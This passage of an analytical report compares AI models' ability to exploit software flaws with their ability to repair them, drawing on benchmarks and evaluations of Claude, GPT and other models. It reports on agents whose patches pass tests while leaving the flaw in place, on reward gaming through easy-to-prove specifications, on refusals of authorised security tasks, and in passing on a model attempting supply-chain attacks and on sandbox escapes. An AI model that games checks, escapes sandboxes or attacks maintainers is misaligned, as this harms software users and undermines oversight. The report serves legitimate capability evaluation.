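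A claim about every input then becomes as easy to check as an exploit. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing proofs suits language models well because if a model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. The defender can now benefit from reinforcement learning and from repeated attempts, since one valid proof in fifty is enough.

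Until recently, writing the proofs cost too much for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026 Anthropic and the startup Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that such proofs no longer need years of expert effort.

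The researchers began with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs and watch for failures. They turned each test into a claim that no input below a certain size could make the test program fail, and Claude wrote proofs of these claims for a checker called Rocq. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, with inputs of up to 64 MB. Each proof covers every possible input of that size, a number more than 150 million digits long.

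OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian report on the project, puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof. According to the report, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, so trying to prove that a program has no flaws is evidently also a good way to find them.

The contrast with seL4 somewhat overstates how much effort was saved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much harder to establish than the absence of crashes. The contrast also compares elapsed time, "a few weeks", with labour measured in person-years. Even so, no team of human experts could have written 180 million lines of proof in that time.

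### What the proofs leave out

The proofs for the 123 libraries cover test programs running on a simplified mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Each program runs alone in a single thread, so it does one thing at a time. OpenNET lists several risks the proofs don't cover, including errors from several threads running at once, code loaded while a program is running, and malfunctioning hardware. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that the test programs use, so other bugs may remain.

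Some of these limits are already easing. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. A week after the Anthropic announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the whole run of an x86 program on Linux. Leip's company, the security firm Zellic, believes this is the first published proof of its kind.

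A wrong or incomplete specification is harder to deal with, because a proof checker can't detect one. A proof that Lunary never crashes could be valid even for the flawed version. A better specification would say who may delete a project. It would also require, as the tests for a Lunary patch do, that users can still manage their own projects. Whoever writes the specification has to think of both conditions.

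This kind of mistake also occurs in mathematics, where proof checkers have a longer history. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), an article on a small news site, reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI (about 13%) did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The proofs in those files could all have been valid proofs of other statements.

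Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modelling the program becomes the main bottleneck. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that does this work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Keles makes a similar point about older projects, noting that people found bugs in seL4 and CompCert, a formally verified compiler, even after experts had closely reviewed them. AI has now made proofs so abundant that most will get much less scrutiny. Keles also doubts that anyone could fully define correct behaviour for some software, such as user interfaces.

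Checking a specification often means going back to tests. In another part of the Anthropic project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of the Python language and proved that it followed a formal description of how Python behaves. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python. According to OpenNET, the results agreed in 99.95% of cases, which leaves roughly 850 programs with different results. The differences were known edge cases, but this comparison, unlike the proof, covered only the programs the researchers tried.

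A model trained to write both the specification and the proof can earn its reward by choosing a claim that is easy to prove but useless to the defender. The Anthropic project reduced this risk by taking its claims from existing fuzz tests. That worked because "the program does not crash" is a useful requirement for almost any library. Rules about who may delete which project differ between applications, so someone has to write them for each one.

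### Whether training has favoured attack

Automatic rewards may have made models' attacking skills grow faster than their defensive ones, but this is still conjecture, and no published experiment appears to test it directly. A good experiment might train two copies of the same model with equal computing power, reward one for exploits and the other for repairs, and compare their progress on the same flaws. Varying the quality of the repair check would show how much of any difference came from that check. Outsiders can't easily infer this from released models because, as Davidson and colleagues note, companies disclose little about how they train their most capable ones.

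The indirect evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic says it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to write exploits, yet the model is skilled at it, which suggests that a model can learn this without being rewarded for exploits. Rewards for general programming could still have contributed, since computers can check much of that work automatically. But those rewards might help repair more than attack, because fixing bugs is an ordinary part of programming. Many projects also already have tests that a developer could use to reward a fix, whereas few come with working exploits.

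Training on such tests could teach a model to pass them before it learns to repair the underlying flaw. This could explain the fragile patches that Mierczuk and colleagues found, but the patches could also be fragile because complete repairs are harder to write, however the model was trained.

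## Experiments that set the same agents to attack and repair

The most direct test of the claim is to give the same AI agents tasks in both attack and repair, and two benchmarks that do this have produced opposite results. On BountyBench, the 2025 benchmark that includes the Lunary flaw, the leading coding agents repaired far more flaws than they exploited. On EVMbench, which OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex exploited about 71% of the flaws in one set and repaired about 42% of those in another.

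### Opposite results from two benchmarks

BountyBench covers 25 open-source systems and 40 flaws in them, for which companies paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Zhang and colleagues made detect, exploit and patch tasks from each flaw. In the detect and exploit tasks, the agent must write an exploit that works on the flawed code and fails on a repaired copy. The agent gets no hints in the detect task, where an exploit can also pass by doing obvious damage, such as taking the server down. In the exploit task, it gets the original bug report and the program that will grade its work. In the patch task, it gets a description of the flaw, and its patch has to stop only one exploit, which the researchers wrote, without breaking the system's normal functions.

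Agents had up to three attempts at each task. The table gives the scores of eight agents, all built on models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Agent | Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI | o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% |
| Custom | GPT-4.1 | 55% | 50% |
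| Custom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 45% |
| Custom | o3-high | 37.5% | 35% |
| Custom | DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50% |

The three commercial coding agents could repair these flaws at least 80% of the time, and no agent could exploit them that often, so defence came first by that threshold. The custom agents, which the researchers built, had more similar success rates at repair and exploitation. The benchmark has only 40 flaws, so the difference between 67.5% and 60% is three flaws.

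Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears twice in the table. It repaired more flaws than it exploited inside Claude Code, but did the reverse inside the custom agent. The o3 model repaired 90% of the flaws with Codex CLI and 35% without it. The custom agents could only type terminal commands and were limited to 50 model calls, while Codex CLI and Claude Code come with tools for reading and editing files. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these tools help with patches but do little for exploits, and may even complicate them. If they are right, BountyBench's results reflect the products built around the models, which companies sold for editing code, as much as the models themselves.

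Refusals may also have widened the gap. Codex CLI with o3 refused to continue 14.1% of the time. The custom agent used the same model, but its instructions described the work as an authorised bug bounty, and it refused 0.37% of the time. If most of Codex CLI's refusals occurred on attack tasks, they would have lowered its exploit score more than its repair score.

EVMbench tests agents on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. Most of the flaws it tests for come from public contests in which auditors compete to find bugs. For the detect score, the agent writes an audit report, and an AI judge counts how many of the known flaws it identified. For the patch score, the agent edits the contracts so that a known attack fails and the original tests still pass. For the exploit score, the agent attacks contracts on a private test blockchain,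 and the grader replays its transactions and checks how much money they moved.

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* lists GPT-5.3-Codex's original scores as 72% on exploits and 41.5% on repairs. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now puts the exploit score at 71.0%, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which came out just over six months earlier.

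OpenAI's explanation is that an attacking agent has an explicit goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, while a repairing agent has to remove a subtle flaw and keep everything else working. This fits the argument from the generation-verification gap, and smart contracts make attacks especially easy to check. A blockchain runs one transaction at a time, and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result, so an agent can rehearse an attack exactly. But easy checking can't be the whole explanation, because the agents on BountyBench could also check their exploits with the grading program, and the best coding agents still did better at repair than at attack.

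### How much the agent knows

Agents on BountyBench knew what was wrong before they started a repair, whereas agents on EVMbench normally had to find the flaw in a large body of code first. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) highlights an experiment in the original EVMbench paper that removed this difference. When GPT-5.2 was told which mechanism was broken, it repaired 90.2% of the flaws, almost exactly the score of the best agents on BountyBench. The original paper concluded that repair was hard on EVMbench mainly because finding the flaws was hard.

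Hints helped attackers as well, raising one exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. With hints, the exploit and repair scores are both above an 80% threshold, and attack's lead shrinks from about 30 percentage points to about five. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different sets of flaws and possibly from different models.

Ignorance may hurt a repairing agent more because the agent gets less feedback than an attacker does. If an attacker tries something and money moves, the attacker knows that a flaw exists and roughly where it is. A contract with an undiscovered flaw still passes all its ordinary tests, so the repairing agent gets no sign that its work is unfinished. OpenAI observed a version of this in the detect task, where agents sometimes stopped after finding one flaw instead of auditing the rest of the code.

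Attackers on BountyBench also did much worse without a description. The best agent completed five of the 40 detect tasks (12.5%). The flaws that agents found without hints were worth $9,700 in bounties, counting a flaw again for each agent that found it. The total rose to $18,705 when Zhang and colleagues told the agents the general category of the weakness, such as a missing permission check. They did not test repair without a description, so BountyBench shows whether attack or repair was easier once someone had reported the flaw, but not which would be easier for a zero-day.

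The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest organised by the American defence research agency DARPA, required systems to find flaws before fixing them. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help, searching real C and Java projects in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43. They therefore patched 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all those planted, although the announcement at one point gives 68% as the share of identified flaws that were patched.

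Attack was therefore ahead, by 86% to 68%, but this is weak evidence for the claim. A system needed only a proof of concept, not an exploit, to show it had found a flaw. It also had little chance of fixing a flaw it had not found. *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), mentions four flaws in a PDF library that no team patched because no team's system ever triggered them. The scoring, however, gave teams good reason to work hard on repair, since a patch could earn up to six points and a crashing input up to two.

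The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and DARPA counts 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had access to the contest's database, count 25 real flaws and 12 that the teams patched. By either count, teams patched about half or more of the real flaws they found. DARPA puts the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes and the average cost at about $152 per competition task.

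These totals probably understate what the systems could do. The second- and third-placed teams' systems stopped working partway through the final, and a software bug kept another team from submitting most of its patches. In later laboratory tests by Zhang, Park and colleagues, simple repair agents could repair nine flaws that no team had repaired.

### Problems with the EVMbench figures

The two headline scores on EVMbench come from different sets of flaws. *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, a blog post from the security company Cantina, lists 120 flaws for detection, 45 for repair and 24 for exploits in the original benchmark. At least 21 of the 45 repair tasks therefore had no matching exploit task.

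The published averages don't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex was better at exploiting or repairing the flaws that both sets share. Its repair score of 41.5% on 45 flaws is about 19 repairs. If all 24 flaws in the exploit set were also in the repair set, the model could have repaired anywhere from none of those 24 to 19 of them, which would be 79% and higher than its exploit score.

Some of the flaws may not exist. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed the newest part of the dataset and found at least four supposedly severe flaws that nobody could exploit. One supposedly let a customer cancel an order twice and collect two refunds, but the second attempt fails because the contract erases the owner's address at the first cancellation and rejects any order without one. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it is developing its own AI security tools, but anyone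 can check its argument against the code. Such mistakes affect the detect score most, because an agent that correctly reports no flaw loses a point.

OpenAI now counts 117 flaws instead of the original 120. The revision barely changed the exploit score, which went from 72.2% to 71.0%.

The exploit score changed much more when Peng and colleagues repeated the test. They ran GPT-5.3-Codex on the original exploit tasks at four levels of reasoning effort, and it scored between 41% and 50%. The best agent in their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 running in Claude Code, scored 61.1%. They ran most agents only once, and some of their results look like noise. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% at its lowest effort setting and 16.7% at the next one up. Still, if GPT-5.3-Codex can exploit about half of these flaws, the difference between that and the 41.5% repair score is small. Peng and colleagues didn't repeat the repair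 tasks, so nobody knows whether that score would have changed too.

Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 real thefts from smart contracts, all of which happened after the models' release. Five agents had six hours to attack each contract on a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft. None of the 110 attempts made a profit, although the best agent in a separate detection test had identified 65% of the flaws it was graded on. These attacks were harder than the EVMbench ones because the agent had to work in the contract's real environment and make a profit. The models date from early 2026 and better ones have followed, but the result suggests that attack had a clear lead only on contest code, where the flaws were simpler or more familiar. The study did not test whether agents could have repaired the 22 contracts.

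### Patches that stop the crash and leave the flaw

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, shows how many patches pass an ordinary test without being real repairs. This is relevant to whether agents can attack before they can repair, although the benchmark has no attacking tasks. The researchers ran 11 agents on 213 tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. The best agent, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but fully solved only 59.2%.

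Those percentages correspond to 207 and 126 tasks, so 81 of the 207 patches that stopped the crash (39%) were wrong. Across all 11 agents, the rates averaged 83.1% and 45.3%, so about 45% of the patches that stopped the crash were wrong.

To find the bad patches, Shen and colleagues used fuzzers to generate more inputs that triggered each flaw, typically a few dozen. A patch had to stop all of them. They also generated harmless inputs and compared the patched program's output with that of a version they had carefully repaired by hand. Finally, the patched program had to pass the project's own tests. When the researchers read the Codex patches that had passed all these checks, they judged that 7.1% still left part of the flaw in place. Correcting for that would lower the agent's score from 59.2% to about 55%.

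Like the mruby patch, 41 of the 81 wrong patches added a check near the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. Others were more drastic. One stopped an overflow in a network analysis program by deleting the whole block of code that reads details of encrypted connections, so the program could no longer read them.

Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent only from 59.2% to 61.5%. One would expect such a small gain if the agent's main problem is that it can't tell a bad patch from a good one, since it stops once the original crash is gone.

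Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are hard to locate, so the 39% figure should not be applied to repairs in general. When a program crashes, a standard tool lists the functions that were running at the time. PatchBench includes only flaws whose proper fix lies outside those functions, so an agent that follows the list will look in the wrong place. In SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark that did not select for this, 92 of 300 flaws (31%) had their proper fix outside the listed functions.

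The AI Cyber Challenge flaws give a similar figure without this selection, though for a much older model. Zhang, Park and colleagues had Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet repair them. Of 53 patches that compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, 20 (37.7%) failed manual review by two people. The figure was 45.6% for a simpler repair agent with the same model. One patch to an image library removed the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another turned relative links inside an archive into absolute ones, when it only needed to check that the links pointed somewhere safe.

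The share of correct patches varied widely among the teams in the contest. It was about 84% for the winning team and 79% for the runner-up, but only 32% and 23% for two other teams. The more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the program again after repairing it, or have a model review the result. One team had no incorrect patches, probably in part because it filtered its patches so strictly, but it earned less than a third as many points for patches as the winner. Defenders can therefore get more trustworthy repairs from the same models if they accept fewer repairs.

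### How the definition of a fix changes the order

BountyBench graded each patch with a single exploit and a set of tests, so some of the patches it counted as repairs were probably wrong. The table below shows how the results would change if the share of wrong patches were the same as for the best agent on PatchBench.

| Agent on BountyBench | Exploited | Repaired, as scored | Repaired, if 39% of passing patches are wrong |
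|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% | 55% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% | 55% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% | 53% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60% | 37% |

Claude Code now does slightly better at attack than at repair. Codex CLI with o3 still does better at repair, but the gap between its two results falls from 17 flaws to about three. None of the agents reaches 80% on either task, so by that threshold neither ability has emerged, and the results don't show which comes first.

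The true correction is probably smaller for BountyBench, because its agents had a description of the flaw and many of its flaws, like Lunary's, need only a short fix in an obvious place. But a correction of zero also seems unlikely, since reviewers of the AI Cyber Challenge patches rejected more than a third even after the project's own tests had passed. Zhang and colleagues accept that their graders could miss a patch that is incomplete or breaks something else, and say that more exploits and tests would increase confidence. Adding each system and its tasks took up to tens of hours.

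The standard for repair matters as much when comparing generations of models. Shen and colleagues ran GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol inside the same open-source agent, OpenHands. GPT-5 stopped the crash in 96.2% of tasks and fully solved 42.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol stopped it in 98.1% and fully solved 58.2%. If stopping the crash is enough, repair was already reliable by the summer of 2025 and has hardly improved since. By the stricter standard, it improved a good deal between the two models but was still unreliable a year later. Whether reliable exploits came before reliable repair therefore depends on which standard is used.

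A stricter standard for attack would make the ability to attack appear later relative to the ability to repair. The attacking half of the AI Cyber Challenge required only a crash or similar failure, whereas BountyBench required an exploit that did a particular kind of harm. EVMbench required the agent to take money from a test contract, and Peng and colleagues required a profit under realistic conditions, which no agent achieved.

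### Different software and remembered fixes

The type of software affects both tasks. Zhang, Park and colleagues found that an ordinary fuzzer with no AI could trigger 30 of the 40 flaws planted in C programs for the AI Cyber Challenge, but only four of the 23 planted in Java programs. A benchmark of C programs will therefore make the first step of an attack look easy, partly for reasons unrelated to AI.

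Repairs also varied in difficulty. Simple agents could usually fix textbook flaws where the crash report pointed to the cause and the repair was to add a missing size check or use a safer setting. They had more trouble with endless loops, which give little indication of where the mistake is. Seven Java flaws, four of them endless loops, went unrepaired by every team and both simple agents. These differences may explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Lunary needed only a one-line change, whereas in PatchBench the cause and the crash could be in different parts of a large program.

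Agents may also remember fixes from their training data. Most of these benchmarks use real flaws in public software, and the developers' patches are usually public too. Shen and colleagues tested for this on SEC-bench, where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had stopped the crash in 97.3% of tasks. They compared the changed lines and surrounding code in each agent's patch with those in the developers' patch. On average, about 25% of the patches from three agents were so similar that the researchers classed them as memorised. The figure was 11% when the same models had no agent tools and saw only the relevant code.

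An agent can write a patch similar to the developers' without having memorized theirs, since many flaws have one natural fix that a competent programmer would also write. Agents can also explore the whole project, which might lead them to the same solution. To make copying harder, Shen and colleagues moved each PatchBench flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it. The share of near-copies then fell almost to zero.

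Memorisation could also raise attack scores. Peng and colleagues note that about 36 of the 40 code repositories in EVMbench come from contests that ended before August 2025, so the models' training data may have included the audit reports and perhaps working exploits. OpenZeppelin makes the same criticism. It is unclear whether this helps attack or repair more. For most open-source software, the project's history contains the correct patch, while a working exploit may never have been published, which would favour repair. But contest reports often explain the attack in detail, which would favour exploits on EVMbench.

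BountyBench offers some evidence that agents can find flaws without having memorized them from training data. Its agents detected flaws worth $9,700 in bounties, of which $7,920 was for flaws made public after the model's training cut-off. However, the agents had very few successes on the detect task, so a handful of valuable bounties accounts for most of that money.

### Scores for newer models

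Neither BountyBench nor EVMbench appears to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026. The closest substitute is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which covers flaws similar to those in PatchBench and has 60 attack tasks and 56 repair tasks. An attacking agent gets the source code with no description of the flaw and must produce an input that crashes the program. A repairing agent gets the crashing input and the crash report. Its patch must stop the crash and make the program behave like the maintainers' repaired version on inputs the agent has not seen.

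On 5 November 2026, a model listed as Wonder had the highest overall score, 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%. The overall score combines attack and repair tasks, so it does not show which a model does better. Even separate scores would be hard to compare, because the attacking agent has to find the flaw, while the repairing agent starts with evidence of where it is.

Refusals also distort the ranking, because Vals AI counts them as failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 39.3%, far below the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.3%, and spent less than four minutes on the average task, compared with nearly eleven for the older model. This looks more like refusal than inability. If attack and repair carry equal weight, a model that refused all 60 attack tasks and completed 44 of the 56 repairs would also score 39.3%. It would get 79% on repair and zero on attack, even if it could write the crashing inputs.

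## Exploit-writing results across successive models

In 2026 Anthropic ran several generations of its Claude models through the same attack tests, which cover finding flaws and exploiting them. Claude became good at finding flaws, a skill both attackers and defenders use, before it became good at exploiting them.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox during a two-week search in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, which is about a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

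The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. A successful exploit had to read and write a file on the target machine, which no web page should be able to do. The model produced two in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both worked only because the researchers had removed some of Firefox's normal protections, including the sandbox. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but they doubted the gap would last very long.

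That changed about a month later, in April, when Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the test. The test now consists of 250 attempts, five for each of 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. An agent gets half credit if it gains partial control of the program without completing the exploit. The table shows results for five models, the last three taken from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1.

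| Model | At least partial control | Working exploit | Share of partial successes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.0% | 72.4% | 86% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98–100% | 98.0% | 98–100% |

Mythos is a more capable class of model than Opus, so part of April's jump comes from the change of class. But Opus itself rose from 0.8% to 52.4% by July, and Anthropic says it did not train Opus 5 specifically for security work. Opus 5 gained partial control nearly as often as Mythos 5, but completed far fewer of the exploits it had started.

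A few easy flaws could account for many of the successes behind Mythos 5.1's score of 98%, so the score doesn't mean that the model can exploit 98% of the flaws. The instructions give the agent one group of crashes as a starting point, but part of the task is to look through the available crashes and pick the most promising one.

In a harder Anthropic test, the agent must find its own flaw in fully patched open-source software before exploiting it. Across roughly 830 entry points, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each caused at least a crash in 79 to 80% of trials, and they took full control in 4, 13 and 17 cases respectively. Finding flaws had levelled off while exploitation was still improving, though even the best model took full control only about 2% of the time. The crash rate is high partly because Anthropic chose entry points with known crashing inputs. Many of the flaws may be impossible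 to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

### ExploitBench

Most older tests count a crash as a success, so they don't measure how far a model gets afterwards. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit-writing into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers, and uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. In the lowest tier, the agent only has to make V8 run the faulty code. It then has to trigger the flaw, gain access to memory inside a barrier that V8 puts around a page's data, reach memory outside that barrier, and finally take control and run code of its own choosing.

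The agent receives the official patch for each flaw, so it knows what was wrong. V8's normal protections stay on, and the agent has 300 turns (one round of reasoning and one action each). Limiting turns instead of time avoids penalising a model whose provider responds slowly.

Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing in uninterrupted attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a total of 21, which includes a second set of attempts in which the test program prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, and Lee and Brumley checked the results.

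The publicly available models could usually trigger the flaws but rarely got much further. Of these, only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached full code execution, on two flaws, and only when it ran inside OpenAI's own agent software. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 of the 16 capabilities, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview. Its average was more than half of Mythos Preview's, but it produced only about a tenth as many complete exploits.

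Several public models gained some control over memory through flaws in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for web programs, but none did so through flaws in the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Mythos Preview succeeded with both types, so a benchmark made up mostly of compiler flaws would have shown the ability to write exploits appearing later and more suddenly.

### Why exploit scores can jump

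An exploit that requires several steps fails if any step fails. If the steps are independent, the exploit's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step, so a modest improvement at every step can greatly increase the number of finished exploits. The table compares two invented tasks, one with two steps and one with ten.

| Success rate at each step | Two-step task | Ten-step task |
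|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 80% | 64% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 98% | 96% | 82% |

When the success rate at each step rises from 70% to 90%, the two-step task succeeds about 1.7 times as often and the ten-step task about 12 times as often. If "reliable" means succeeding 80% of the time, each step must succeed about 90% of the time for the two-step task to be reliable and about 98% for the ten-step task.

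Something similar happened in the Firefox test. Mythos Preview gained partial control about 5.5 times as often as Opus 4.6, and was about 16 times as likely to finish an exploit once it had partial control. Those two improvements multiply to give the 90-fold increase from two exploits to 181.

Real steps are less independent than the ones in the example. An agent can often retry a failed step, and two tries with a 70% chance each give it a 91% chance of succeeding. Some flaws can't be exploited at all, which limits how many an agent can exploit, however skilled it is. Still, the example shows how a steadily improving model could first become good at finding flaws and then, fairly abruptly, at exploiting them.

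The same reasoning applies to repair. A patch that stops one crash may take only a couple of steps, but for a complete repair the agent must find the underlying mistake, correct it everywhere it matters and keep the program working. Because the chances of success at each step multiply, an agent is more likely to complete whichever task has fewer difficult steps, which may be attack for one flaw and repair for another.

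### ExploitGym and the effect of protections

In the ExploitGym benchmark, agents start with an input that triggers a flaw. It covers 898 flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per flaw with standard protections turned off. They then turned the protections on and had each agent retry the flaws it had exploited.

| Model | Exploits with protections off | Exploits with protections on |
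|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |

Protections stopped most of the exploits, including all of those from Opus 4.6. With protections on, as they are when people normally run the software, Mythos Preview could still exploit about 5% of the flaws in the benchmark.

Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, apparently because it gave up sooner. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, and often concluded that a flaw was unexploitable. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of persistence as well as skill.

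Extra time mostly helped the stronger model. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview went from 127 exploits after two hours to 204 after six, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. The two-hour results therefore understate the gap between the models.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain. Wang and colleagues count an exploit only if it uses the assigned flaw. If exploits of other flaws are also counted, the totals are 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview also had an extra file of instructions.

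Anthropic helped run the Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview trials, and Claude alone judged whether their exploits used the assigned flaw. Two AI judges assessed exploits from other companies' models, and people settled disagreements. In an audit, Claude wrongly accepted two of 28 exploits that used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, far too few to explain its lead over Opus 4.6.

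### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

Anthropic developed SCONE-bench with outside researchers to test whether models can steal money from smart contracts. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that had been attacked in the real world, with every attack reported after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts per contract on a simulated blockchain. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12, taking a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

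The researchers report that the amount taken by Anthropic's best models has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That is a poor measure of how fast their skill is growing, because a model's total can jump when it learns to exploit one especially valuable contract. The result does show that newer models could profit from flaws they had to find themselves. In the test by Peng and colleagues described earlier, older agents made no profit in 110 attempts at similar thefts. The newer models' greater ability probably explains part of the difference, but the older agents also had only one attempt per contract.

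### Scores for the newest models

The newest detailed scores on these benchmarks appear to be from September 2026. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%). It averaged 11.80 of the 16 capabilities without prompts to continue, compared with 9.55 for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same benchmark. Penligent, a security company that reproduces OpenAI's figures, gives 78.5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that Astra's score combines the results of five attempts at each flaw, so it can't be compared directly with Mythos 5.1's 54%, which is the success rate of single runs.

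Astra may also have seen some of the flaws, or exploits for them, during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that the company built for this reason, using 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol is likely to have seen these flaws before. Astra still achieved full code execution on them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text.

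Attackers can still exploit a flaw after its patch is published, on systems that have not yet installed the patch. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox security patches. But a model that can exploit a known flaw may not be able to find a new one in a well-protected system. ExploitBench does not test this ability because it gives the agent the flaw at the start.

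Other tests suggest that Astra can sometimes both find and exploit unknown flaws. It found and used two zero-days during OpenAI's test of recent flaws. In separate tests led by security experts, it found unknown flaws in a protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside evaluation on real systems with no planted flaws. Astra exploited several zero-days, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the hardest category.

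Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The company says the model is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### The missing results for repair

None of these benchmarks tracks how well the same models repair the flaws they exploit. Ben Asher and colleagues judged Opus 4.6 better at fixing flaws than exploiting them, which suggests that defence came first in this case, contrary to the general claim. However, they gave no success rate for repairs. Their automatic checks confirmed that the original bug no longer occurred and that existing tests still passed, but many incomplete patches in PatchBench met this standard.

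A matched test of patching would be fairly easy to build. Mozilla has already repaired the Firefox flaws, so researchers could ask each model for a patch, compare it with Mozilla's own patch, and grade it by PatchBench's strictest standard. Running Opus 4.6 and its successors through that test would show whether complete repair became reliable before or after exploitation.

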